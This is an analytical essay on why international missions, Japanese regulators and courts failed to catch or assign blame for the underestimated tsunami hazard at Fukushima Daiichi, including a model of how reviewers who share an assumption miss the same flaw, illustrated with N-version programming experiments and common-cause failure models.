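The reviewers could not check everything in six days, and countries would soon stop inviting reviews that began by doubting every statement. But the reviewers could have picked one natural hazard at one old plant and asked for its current estimate, the licensed value and NISA's assessment of the difference. For tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi, they would have learned that the current estimate was 5.7 m, the licensed value was 3.122 m, and NISA had not assessed the difference.

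### The missions to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

On 16 July 2007, eighteen days after members of the IRRS team visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck beneath the seabed about 16 km from the plant. The shaking was well above the plant's design values. The running reactors shut down automatically, a transformer caught fire and a very small amount of radioactive material escaped. The IRRS report, published five months later, does not mention the earthquake.

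NISA invited the IAEA to send a fact-finding team in August 2007 and a follow-up team in January 2008. The IAEA and NISA agreed on three subjects for the second visit: the design values for ground motion, the condition of the plant's structures and equipment, and fire safety (IAEA 2008). Of the ten outside experts, four covered earthquake hazards, five the plant and one fire. Their findings on earthquake hazards mention tsunamis only because Japanese researchers had used tsunami records to help identify the fault that moved.

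These specialists came much closer to identifying the problem at Fukushima than the regulators had in June. They observed that recent hazard studies for nuclear sites had consistently given higher values than those of earlier decades. In the previous two years, shaking at two other Japanese plants had exceeded their design values. TEPCO knew of the trend toward higher values because it was a major contributor to an IAEA programme on re-evaluating existing plants for earthquakes.

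When TEPCO obtained its construction permit for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, one offshore fault was thought to be 7 km long and inactive. Investigators concluded in 2003 that it was active and 20 km long, and after the earthquake they put it at 23 km or more. They had still not established whether it was the fault that had moved. Engineers use a fault's length to estimate the largest earthquake it can produce. The tsunami calculations for Fukushima contained the same kind of error, because engineers underestimated the earthquakes that the sea floor could produce.

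The specialists also advised that where experts offered several credible interpretations of the same data, TEPCO should include the alternatives in its hazard evaluation, whether it calculated a single worst case or a probability. They warned that collecting more data could raise the estimated hazard as well as lower it.

The IAEA published this advice on 26 February 2008. Five months later TEPCO had two credible interpretations of the Japan Trench, one of which gave water levels of up to 15.7 m at Fukushima Daiichi. It kept the lower design height and referred the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The advice concerned shaking at another site, so TEPCO did not disobey it. But the principle also applied to tsunamis, and TEPCO's tsunami engineers worked in the centre that was restoring Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

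Other findings from the two missions gave reassurance that later proved misleading. The specialists found the NSC's 2006 seismic guide "very much in line" with the IAEA's guide on earthquake hazards. That judgement covered methods for identifying faults and estimating ground motion, but not the NSC guide's brief requirement on tsunamis.

The safety equipment at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had also come through the earthquake remarkably well. The experts attributed this partly to cautious design and rightly wanted to know how much margin the Japanese methods had provided. Their confidence had some basis for earthquakes, because equipment can often withstand more shaking than it was designed for. Equipment has no such margin against flooding, so its performance in the earthquake was no evidence of how a plant would behave in a tsunami.

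Engineers commonly assume that a plant loses its connection to the grid when ground acceleration exceeds about a quarter of gravity. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had kept its connection through much stronger shaking at the surface, so the August team suggested that the assumption might be too cautious in countries such as Japan, where electrical equipment was relatively well designed against earthquakes. The team wanted detailed studies before anyone relaxed the assumption. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 contradicted the team's suggestion when it cut all six lines to Fukushima Daiichi and all three to Tokai-2.

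The August team also reported a flood in a reactor building. Soil movement had broken a fire-fighting pipe beside unit 1, and about 2,000 cubic metres of water entered the building at ground level through an opening for cables. The water ran down through stairwells and holes in the floors to the fifth basement level, 38 m below ground, where it stood 40 cm deep. The flood did not appear to have damaged important equipment, although TEPCO had not finished its evaluation.

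The experts classed the basement flooding at the TEPCO plant as one of several ways in which an earthquake can make one piece of equipment damage another. They advised looking for such weaknesses during plant inspections, and the follow-up mission did no further work on the subject. The classification made sense because the agreed scope was earthquake damage. But it meant that the experts treated the flooding as a problem with pipes and supports, although it had also shown how water at ground level can reach a basement. At Fukushima Daiichi, the switchgear connecting two generators that survived the tsunami was in a basement.

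Like the IRRS team, the experts could not order changes. The IAEA stated at the front of its report that the findings were only meant to help national decision makers, who alone were responsible for regulating the plants.

### What a mission reported when Japan asked about tsunamis

After the accident, the Japanese government and the IAEA agreed on a mission to study it. From 24 May to 2 June 2011, a team led by the British regulator Mike Weightman met Japanese officials and visited Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Tokai-2. According to the IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), external events of natural origin were the first item in the mission's scope, and one of the team's three working groups dealt only with them.

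This team concluded that TEPCO had underestimated the tsunami hazard. After 2002, TEPCO had raised the expected tsunami height to 5.7 m without changing the licensing documents, and in reality the plant was no longer a dry site. The protection TEPCO then added was insufficient, and NISA had neither reviewed nor approved it. The team also found that TEPCO's preparations for severe accidents could not cope with failures at several reactors at once.

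Several members of the 2011 IAEA mission had taken part in the earlier ones. Philippe Jamet, then a director at the IAEA, gave the closing remarks at the IRRS exit meeting in 2007 and led the follow-up at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. By 2011 he worked for the French regulator and was Weightman's deputy on the mission. Antonio Godoy, who was responsible for the IAEA's work on natural hazards and site evaluation in 2008, and Aybars Gürpinar, an earthquake specialist, served on both the 2008 and 2011 teams. A lack of expertise at the IAEA is therefore a poor explanation for why the earlier missions missed the tsunami risk.

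The comparison is not a fair test of scope alone, because the 2011 team already knew that the plant's tsunami protection had failed. But the IRRS team could have found in 2007, without hindsight, that TEPCO had adopted a new tsunami height without changing the licence and that NISA had not reviewed the protective measures. The team had studied how NISA approved plant modifications and had noted that some needed only a notification. To find these facts, it would have had to trace one modification at Fukushima Daiichi from the reason for it to NISA's response.

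Despite its scope, the 2011 team also depended on its hosts for information. Its conclusions give 5.7 m as the expected tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi and mention neither the 15.7 m TEPCO had calculated in 2008 nor the company's revised figure of 6.1 m from 2009. The team said the Japanese government had supplied all the relevant information it had readily available. The team also reported that Tokai-2 had a design tsunami height of 6.61 m when it was built, but the IAEA's 2015 volumes stated that the original design had none. The team recommended a follow-up to the 2007 review of NISA, but Japan had replaced NISA with a new regulator by the time the next IRRS team came in 2016.

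## Whether international standards and practice had the same gap

The IAEA team that reviewed NISA in 2007 used no standard on natural hazards, although the IAEA had published its first guide on flooding at coastal nuclear plants in 1983. The mistake at Fukushima Daiichi was mainly Japanese if an assessor following the IAEA's guides would have found the tsunami risk and other countries followed those guides. Inviting more foreign regulators to Japan would have helped little if they were as likely as NISA to miss the risk.

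The Carnegie Endowment blamed Japan and called the accident preventable. It argued that TEPCO and NISA might have predicted a huge tsunami if they had followed international practice, and it chose "might" over "would" because natural hazards are hard to predict. It was more confident that the plant would have withstood the wave if TEPCO had upgraded it to the best standards of the time. The two claims need separate evidence, since a well-protected plant can survive a flood that nobody predicted.

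### What the IAEA's flood guides asked for

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the IAEA called for computer modelling of tsunamis in its 1983 guide. In 2003 it published a new guide covering everything an assessor should consider, including the force of the water and the debris it carries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also required operators to consider these effects, which the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had left out of its 2002 method.

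In December 2004, a tsunami in the Indian Ocean flooded the seawater pumps of the Madras nuclear plant in India. The IAEA then worked with the World Meteorological Organization to revise its guide and began a project on assessing tsunami hazards, supported mainly by Japan and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thought that Japan's part in this project made its inaction worse, because its officials should have known how far behind they were. But the project is also evidence that international methods were still being developed. The Fukushima accident happened more than six years after the Indian Ocean tsunami, and nobody had applied the findings at Fukushima Daiichi by then.

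Japan's stated principle was no weaker than the IAEA's. *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* describes the standard Japanese procedure. The assessor compares the largest historical tsunami with reliable data to the tsunami that would follow the largest earthquake possible according to current science, and adopts the higher water level. The result depends on what the assessor thinks is scientifically possible, and the paper stresses that such rules still require expert judgement.

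The paper also repeats a charge that the Fukushima calculation contained basic flaws "which almost nobody experienced in tsunami engineering would have made". This is too sweeping a criticism of the choice of earthquakes, because experienced tsunami specialists sat on the society's subcommittee, and its standard list left out the trench off Fukushima. The charge is fairer as a criticism of TEPCO's own work. The society's method required run-up calculations to consider the detailed layout of the plant, and the IAEA's 2011 mission thought that TEPCO had not done this.

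### The height the guides would have given

The IAEA's guides prescribed evidence and methods, but the estimated tsunami height depended on how an assessor applied them. Modelling alone would not have been enough, because TEPCO modelled tsunamis in 2002 and got 5.7 m. Accounting for the force of the water and debris would have shown how much damage a flood could do, but it would not have raised the estimated water level. A more detailed run-up calculation might have shown that even a 5.7 m tsunami could reach the seawater pumps, but it would not have warned of a threat to the main buildings.

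The IAEA's requirement to use prehistoric evidence would have changed more. An assessor planning for the usual 10,000-year event could not have left out the tsunami of 869. In TEPCO's simulation of that tsunami, the water reached about 9 m at the shore and did not flood the ground around the reactors, which was at 10 m. A strict reading would have led to a higher figure. Tsunamis like the one in 869 apparently struck this coast every thousand years, so about ten would occur in 10,000 years. The largest of them would probably exceed the one in 869, though nobody had the data to say by how much.

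TEPCO calculated its highest tsunami estimate, 15.7 m, using a Japanese method and a forecast by Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. The IAEA's guides could have encouraged TEPCO to take that forecast seriously, but an assessor who sided with the sceptical seismologists could have followed the guides and arrived at an estimate of around 9 m, so the Carnegie Endowment was about right to say "might".

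Foreign guidance was unlikely to correct the underlying science. As late as 11 January 2011, the Headquarters repeated its forecast of a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within 30 years. The earthquake that struck two months later had almost 180 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 7.5. People outside the nuclear industry also underestimated the danger. *Tracing woody-organic tsunami deposits of the 2011 Tohoku-oki event in Misawa (Japan)*, a study of the sand and plant remains the tsunami left behind, attributes this partly to growing trust in seawalls designed for smaller earthquakes.

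The Carnegie Endowment replied that Japan's history alone should have made TEPCO and NISA more cautious. It listed twelve tsunamis in and around Japan since 1498 that had exceeded 10 m, including six that had exceeded 20 m. The list gives good reason to distrust a figure of 3 m, but it does little to show what the right figure for Fukushima was, because it records each tsunami's greatest height anywhere, and the shape of the coast strongly affects how high a tsunami gets.

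### Flood protection in France and Taiwan

In December 1999 a storm surge at high tide exceeded the design-basis flood of the Blayais nuclear plant in France. Water flooded two reactor units, and the plant lost part of its power supply, some telephone links and road access. French authorities found that the dikes were too low and that rooms with emergency equipment were poorly protected.

The regulators treated this as a failure in how France assessed hazards, so they ordered all nineteen nuclear stations to identify every phenomenon that could cause a flood. Every station had to waterproof the lower parts of its buildings and the rooms containing emergency equipment, and some had to raise their dikes and walls. The regulators also had each plant's safety reassessed for combinations of extreme natural events. The work took seven years and cost the owner, Électricité de France, 110 million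 euros, or less than 6 million per station.

Waterproofing made the plants less dependent on the accuracy of any one flood estimate, and it might have been the measure that transferred best to Fukushima Daiichi. Japan could have learned of it through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, of which it is a member and which studied the Blayais flood between 1999 and 2001. Japanese industry officials told the Carnegie Endowment that their experts knew about the flood but did not rigorously re-examine their own plants.

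Justice Mamoru Miura, dissenting from a ruling by the Supreme Court of Japan (2022), described a workshop on flooding that NISA had set up with JNES. There and at a related conference, NISA received reports of floods at foreign plants and the results of a study of flooding at Fukushima Daiichi itself. Instead of deciding to act on this information, NISA left the matter to the back-check, which TEPCO never finished.

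France is an imperfect example of foresight, however, because its regulators acted only after the flood at Blayais exposed their error. Belgium reassessed its plants in light of that flood in 2006 and 2007, but had not carried out all the resulting recommendations by March 2011.

Taiwan planned for higher tsunamis from the start. Its Chinshan plant, built in the 1970s, had two reactors of essentially the same design as units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi. The designers assumed a tsunami of up to 10.73 m and built the plant at 12 m. They also installed two gas turbine generators at 22 m and two water reservoirs at 62 m, which could provide emergency cooling if the plant lost its seawater supply. A second plant, Kuosheng, was designed for a tsunami of 10.28 m and also stood at 12 m, with generators at 22 m and reservoirs at 90 m.

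The Carnegie Endowment presented Taiwan as an example of good siting, but the 2011 tsunami would have flooded 12 m ground as well, as a smaller wave did at Fukushima Daini. In such a flood, Chinshan would have had the advantage of generators and reservoirs higher up. Even those generators might have been useless if the flood had destroyed the switchgear connecting them to the reactors, as happened with two generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

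The Carnegie Endowment also noted that the Fukushima Daiichi site was more level than Taiwan's. This excuses TEPCO less than it seems to, because emergency equipment could have gone on the 30 m ground where the main administrative building stood, and TEPCO itself had cut down the rest of the site's high ground.

### Weaknesses that other countries shared

Other countries had done less to prepare for losing the ultimate heat sink. After the accident, regulators in the European Union reported that they had no national requirements for a backup heat sink that would survive a severe external event. Germany did not require a second heat sink, and in France the only reactor with one was under construction at Flamanville. Swiss regulators examined a reactor with some features similar to those at Fukushima, found that it would have needed an alternative to its river water, and required one.

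Some owners had gone further than the rules required. The Borssele plant in the Netherlands had eight deep wells designed to withstand earthquakes and floods. Sizewell B in Britain could release heat into the air, although examiners later found possible flooding weaknesses there too. Several Swiss plants had groundwater wells. Most French reactors had no such alternative if a flood destroyed their pumps.

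Protection against blackouts was also uneven. From 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to withstand a total loss of alternating-current power for four to eight hours, far less than the more than nine days that the blackout lasted at Fukushima Daiichi units 1 and 2. Senior European experts told the Carnegie Endowment that the Fukushima Daiichi units probably met the American criteria, and one thought the on-site power supply at many American plants was no stronger than theirs.

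German and Belgian plants had more emergency generators, some of them in bunkers or separate protected buildings. Some of the protection abroad was designed for dangers other than flooding. German designers in the 1970s planned for the crash of an F-104 fighter, because 292 of the air force's 916 had crashed in the previous decade. American regulators ordered extra measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An American expert said that his government had encouraged Japan to adopt similar measures, and that they might have saved the reactors. These countries were better prepared for an event like Fukushima, but this does not show that their regulators would have questioned a tsunami estimate.

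Other countries also approved old reactors without looking at their hazards. The Carnegie Endowment reported that advanced nuclear countries besides Japan concentrated on ageing equipment when they extended a reactor's operating life, and that IAEA peer reviews had criticised some of them for it.

Regulators in other countries had also approved design bases that underestimated natural events. The design basis proved too low at Blayais in 1999 and at Madras in 2004, and an earthquake slightly exceeded it at North Anna in the United States in August 2011. The reactors that were running in these cases shut down safely.

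The evidence suggests that international standards and practice shared only part of Japan's gap. Several countries had better flood protection than Japan, and the IAEA's guides would have produced a higher tsunami estimate than the one TEPCO used. The shared weakness was that no outsider, including the 2007 mission to NISA, checked whether a country had applied the guides to a particular plant.

### What the Japanese courts decided

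Japanese courts have also considered whether anyone should have foreseen and prevented the accident. They reached different answers in three sets of proceedings, and the table gives the main rulings.

| Proceedings | Court and date | Result | On foreseeing the tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuees against the state | Supreme Court, June 2022 | State not liable | Not decided |
| Prosecution of three TEPCO executives | Supreme Court, March 2025 | Acquittals upheld | Tsunami of that size not foreseeable |
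| Shareholders against four executives | Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Executives liable for about 13 trillion yen | Foreseeable |
| Shareholders against four executives | Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Award reversed | Not foreseeable |

Four groups of evacuees, in Fukushima, Gunma, Chiba and Ehime prefectures, sued the state. According to the industry body JAIF, high courts had found the state liable in every case except Gunma's. One of these courts, in Sendai, held in 2020 that by the end of 2002 the economy minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, and that he should have used his powers by the end of 2006.

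The Supreme Court overturned this on 17 June 2022 by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the Headquarters' evaluation, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall against the tsunami it calculated in 2008, mainly to protect the south-eastern side of the site. The actual tsunami also came over the eastern side, and the water near the main buildings was up to about 5.5 m deep, compared with 2.6 m in the calculation. The majority concluded that the accident would probably have happened anyway, so the state's inaction had not legally caused it.

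This argument assumes that TEPCO would have built a seawall and done nothing else. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno defended that assumption in a concurring opinion, the fullest reply to the claim that the accident was preventable. He wrote that before 2011 a seawall was the accepted protection, and that no expert appeared to have argued seriously for adding other measures. He compared the case to a medical accident that a new treatment might have prevented. If neither the law nor medical standards required the treatment at the time, a court could not blame the hospital for not using it. But he found it hard to avoid the feeling that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to examine the Headquarters' evaluation.

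Miura answered that NISA and TEPCO should not benefit from their own failure to hold a discussion. He thought the minister could have recognised the danger by about July 2003, a year after the Headquarters published its evaluation. He argued that once TEPCO knew water might cover the site, it had to protect the emergency power supply until a wall was finished, and keep that protection afterwards in case the wall proved too low. Work on doors and pipe openings would have been much quicker than building a wall.

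The physical evidence favours Miura. He pointed out that the tsunami had not significantly damaged the outer walls and pillars of the main buildings, and that water had entered through doorways and other openings. At Tokai-2, the operator had sealed the pipe openings in one of two seawater pump pits but had not finished the other. Water got into the unfinished pit that same afternoon and disabled a pump, which left the plant without one of its emergency generators, while the sealed pit stayed dry. This shows that sealing openings can work, but the flood was much shallower than at Fukushima Daiichi, so it does not show that the seals would have held under 5 m of water.

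Kanno's account of custom in Japan was better supported than his account of practice elsewhere. Kimiko Fukutake, the lead lawyer for the Chiba evacuees, objected that France had been waterproofing equipment rooms since the Blayais flood and that the operators of Tokai-2 and Hamaoka had done some of this work in Japan (Fukutake, in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*). She was an advocate in the case, but the Carnegie Endowment's account of the French upgrades supports her point about France. However, French regulators had ordered waterproofing against floods of any cause, while Kanno was writing about tsunamis.

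Justice Koichi Kusano reached the majority's conclusion by different reasoning. He considered whether the plant would have survived an earthquake only as large as the Headquarters predicted. He reasoned that it would have shaken the land too weakly to cut the power lines, and that the shallower flood would have spared much of the switchgear. Unit 3 would have kept its power because it happened to be drawing electricity through unit 2 that day, and unit 4's fuel was already out of the reactor. Kusano wrote that he was "filled with horror" at how much of this depended on chance, and that this reliance on luck could be a strong ground for finding that the state had failed in its duty. His reasoning covers only two sizes of earthquake, and one in between might have both cut the power lines and flooded the site.

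According to the dissent, NISA asked TEPCO in August 2002, days after the Headquarters published its evaluation, to explain what it meant for the plant. TEPCO replied that tsunami earthquakes happened only in special places, and NISA told it to find out the reasons for the Headquarters' conclusion. TEPCO then consulted one member of the expert group, who said the group had adopted the conclusion over his or her objection. TEPCO told NISA that it would deal with the matter through probability studies, and NISA accepted this. NISA therefore knew of the forecast almost nine years before the tsunami.

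Miura also disputed the view that NISA lacked the power to order changes at an existing plant. The state argued that the minister's power to enforce technical standards did not extend to a reactor's basic design. Miura held that it did, so officials may have had more authority than they believed. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the minister could have ordered changes.

### The cases against TEPCO's executives

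Prosecutors had declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel voted twice for prosecution, and court-appointed lawyers indicted three former executives in 2016. The charges concerned the deaths of 44 people, mainly sick and elderly patients whom the authorities had evacuated. The Tokyo District Court acquitted the executives in September 2019. According to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, the judges doubted that the Headquarters' evaluation was objectively reliable. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023.

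On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, who had referred the evaluation to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died. According to Newsday, the court's reason was that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of the size that struck. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the verdicts became final on 11 March, the fourteenth anniversary of the accident.

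The shareholders' case depended on the same evaluation, which the Tokyo District Court found "scientifically credible" in July 2022 (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The judges thought the executives could have prevented the disaster by taking the available data more seriously (Yamaguchi, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, 2022). They wrote that the four executives "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety" (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022).

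The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025. It held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, and the shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court (MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025)).

### Liability and knowledge

None of these rulings settles whether the hazard was reasonably knowable. The 2022 ruling on state liability is the most often misread, because it favoured the state without deciding that question. Experts quoted by Stars and Stripes (2022) criticised the judges for not addressing the major issues. The majority accepted TEPCO's 2008 calculation as a reasonable estimate for "the worst scenario imaginable of the time", and the forecast and method behind that calculation had both been public since 2002. The ruling therefore supports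 the view that someone could have calculated a flood on the site years before 2011, though perhaps a shallower one than the real flood.

The criminal courts asked whether particular people should have foreseen what happened, and they needed stronger proof than a civil court would. Their finding that a tsunami of the actual size was unforeseeable is consistent with what most seismologists expected. A safety regulator needs to ask about a smaller tsunami, because waiting until somebody had predicted the exact wave would mean never acting in time. Fukutake's objection to the 2022 ruling applies here too, since a much smaller tsunami than the real one could have risen above the ground around the reactors and disabled the emergency power.

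Judges also weigh the burden that precautions would have placed on a defendant. CNIC reported that the High Court considered how a shutdown would have affected electricity supply and prices. A court may reasonably want strong evidence before holding that executives should have shut down a power station, but strengthening doors, waterproofing switchgear or moving a generator uphill calls for much less certainty, so the risk could have warranted these measures even if it did not warrant a shutdown.

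Kanno judged TEPCO and the state partly by what the industry generally did. This is a normal and fair way to decide who must pay, but the more widely an industry shares an omission, the harder it becomes to hold any one member liable for it. An acquittal or a dismissed claim may therefore reflect how common the mistake was, and it is weak evidence of whether experts could have found it.

Toyoshi Fuketa was chairman of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA and the NSC. On the day of the 2022 ruling, he noted that the court had found no illegality in the state's inaction, but that investigations of the accident had identified many problems with how Japan regulated nuclear power.

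## Why several layers of review can miss the same hazard

People naturally call for more review after an accident like the one at Fukushima Daiichi, since each added reviewer might find the mistake. An added reviewer helps more if they would make different mistakes from the others. Engineers and regulators who rely on the same list of earthquakes are likely to leave out the same earthquake.

### The arithmetic of a shared assumption

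Suppose n reviewers examine a plant that has a dangerous flaw. With probability q they all hold an assumption that hides the flaw, and none of them finds it. Otherwise each reviewer misses it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that everyone misses it is

q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

Each extra reviewer multiplies pⁿ by p but leaves q unchanged. The table gives the chance of a complete miss when p is 10%.

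| Reviewers | No shared assumption | 5% chance of a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

A fourth reviewer cuts the chance of a miss to a tenth of its previous value if the reviewers have no shared assumption, but makes almost no difference if they have one. Halving q to 2.5% would help far more, because three reviewers would then miss the flaw only 2.60% of the time. As reviewers are added, the shared assumption accounts for a larger share of the missed flaws, from about a third with one reviewer to 98% with three.

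The formula optimistically assumes that every reviewer has the same chance of missing the hazard. If the chances differ, their product replaces pⁿ, and a reviewer whose remit excludes the hazard has a p of 1. If only one of three reviewers looks at tsunami heights, the chance that all three miss the hazard is 14.5%, the same as with that reviewer alone.

The formula also fits the IAEA's missions to Japan. Their narrow scope made p equal to 1 for tsunamis. Ranking a weakness low also raises p, because a finding that nobody pursues has little effect. Accepting a host's assurance raises q, because the reviewer adopts the host's assumption. Adding reviewers with the same terms of reference would not have fixed any of these problems.

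### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In a method called N-version programming, several people or teams write programs from the same specification. A computer runs them all on the same input and takes the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that a common test would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson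 then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code about the experiment and its successors. In two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

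About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the programmers' understanding of mathematics, not to the specification. The common faults they analysed occurred at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of them.

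People who worked separately still made similar errors on the hard part of the problem. The trench off Fukushima was similarly hard for tsunami engineers and seismologists to assess, and two experts who had never met could both have taken the gap in its earthquake record as a sign that it was safe.

Knight and Leveson could not have detected a mistake that all 27 programs shared with the reference program. They thought such a mistake very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their conclusion. The problem is more serious for peer reviewers, because nothing prompts them to look for a hazard that is missing from the standard they compare a country with. The researchers also suggested that testing might catch mistakes found in only one program and miss those that several programs share. If review works in the same way, a plant that has passed many reviews still has most of the dangers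 that reviewers tend to overlook.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of its subjects had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. Some of the method's advocates attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two complained that critics had described their work inaccurately. Other researchers have since replicated the finding, though the share of common faults varied, according to The Shape of Code.

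The latest replication used the same specification but replaced the students with AI coding agents, systems that write and test software from instructions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) combined five agent systems, 23 AI models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

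Ron and colleagues still found that redundancy helped. Taking a majority vote in every possible group of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most groups never failed. Those that did averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so voting had removed nearly all the failures that the formula represents with p and left one cluster of shared mistakes, represented by q.

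A single reviewer can expose a hazard that all the others have missed, whereas a vote among three programs goes wrong when two of them are wrong. But someone must act on the reviewer's finding. TEPCO's own engineers calculated in 2008 that water could reach 15.7 m, but the plant's defences stayed as they were.

### How reactor analysts model common causes

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate something like q for machines. They cannot calculate the risk of losing a safety system by multiplying the failure rates of its duplicate pumps, because a single cause can disable several pumps at once. To account for these common-cause failures, they look for features the machines share, such as their design, location or maintenance crew.

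The simplest method is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the chance that a pump fails when needed, and β the fraction of failures that come from a common cause. The chance that all n pumps fail is then roughly

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ,

which has nearly the same form as the formula for reviewers. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in a thousand attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in a million attempts. With β at only 1%, they would do so about eleven times in a million. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, as the software company PTC explains in its manual page *Beta Factor Model*. This is too pessimistic for many faults but a fair description of the flood that reached the basements at Fukushima Daiichi.

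American analysts mostly use finer models, such as the alpha-factor model. For a group of m machines, it uses the numbers

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k machines failed from the same cause. If a pair of pumps had a hundred recorded failures and one of them disabled both, α₂ would be 1%.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, separated the failures by cause. In their starting estimates, the factors for environmental causes, which include fire, debris and acts of nature, were two to three times as high as those for all causes together. The factors for faults inside a component were about half as high. This is expected because heat or debris can reach every machine in a room, whereas a worn part usually belongs to only one.

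These models depend on records of past failures, which have become less frequent. The US database contained about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 but about three a year between 2017 and 2020. The drop is good for the plants, but it makes the estimates harder to produce. The database also counts events one reactor unit at a time, so it is little help with a cause that strikes several units on one site. Ma and colleagues reported plans for a limited study of failures across units.

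Shared omissions by reviewers are harder to count than failed pumps. Testers record pump failures, but an assumption that hides a hazard may come to light only through new research or an accident. Analysts therefore cannot estimate q for a group of regulators with any confidence. They can still look for links between reviewers, as they do for machines, by asking whether the reviewers used the same data, methods and advisers.

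### What common standards gain and lose

Common standards can make each reviewer better, because a reviewer with a good list is less likely to forget something on it. They also let teams in different countries compare their results. But if the list omits a hazard, all the reviewers may miss it. Whether the benefits outweigh this risk depends on how much the list leaves out, as the following hypothetical figures illustrate.

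Suppose three harmonised reviewers, who use the same list, each miss 5% of the hazards on it, independently of one another. Together they miss 80% of the hazards that are not on it. Three separate reviewers have no common list, and each misses 20% of all hazards, so all three miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. If u is the share of hazards missing from the list, the harmonised reviewers all miss

(1 − u) × 0.05³ + 0.8u.

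This exceeds 0.8% once u passes about 1%. So if the list omits slightly more than one hazard in a hundred, the harmonised reviewers do worse overall, even though they are four times as reliable on any listed hazard.

Knight and Leveson's experiment makes it doubtful that separate reviewers err independently. If they also have a 5% chance of all missing a hazard for a shared reason, together they miss 5.76% of hazards, and the harmonised reviewers do better until u reaches about 7%. But the harmonised reviewers could also all miss a listed hazard for a shared reason, for instance if they used the same wrong data. If the chance of this is also 5%, the threshold falls back to about 1%.

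| Chance of a common miss | Share of unlisted hazards above which harmonising does worse |
|---|---|
| None for either group | about 1% |
| 5% for the separate reviewers only | about 7% |
| 5% for both groups, on listed hazards for the harmonised one | about 1% |

With the same figures, a team of two harmonised reviewers and one separate reviewer would miss about 0.2% of hazards when 1% are unlisted (u = 1%), compared with 0.8% for three reviewers of either kind. This assumes that the two harmonised reviewers together still miss 80% of unlisted hazards, and that the separate reviewer's misses are unrelated to theirs. The gain comes from the separate reviewer, who might notice an unlisted hazard, and it would shrink if that reviewer had learned the subject from the same textbooks as the other two.

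Nobody can measure u directly, and it is not always clear what counts as unlisted. Tsunamis appeared in the IAEA's standards and in the NSC's 2006 guide, so a reviewer with a checklist could have ticked the item after seeing TEPCO's calculation of 5.7 m. The missing entry was in the list of earthquakes that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had drawn up for its method, so a reviewer who did not read the underlying documents could have thought the checklist was complete.

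A common standard can also be better than the local one it replaces. If TEPCO had followed the IAEA's requirement to use prehistoric evidence, it would probably have raised its tsunami estimate, though perhaps not enough to protect the main buildings.

### Why institutions grow alike

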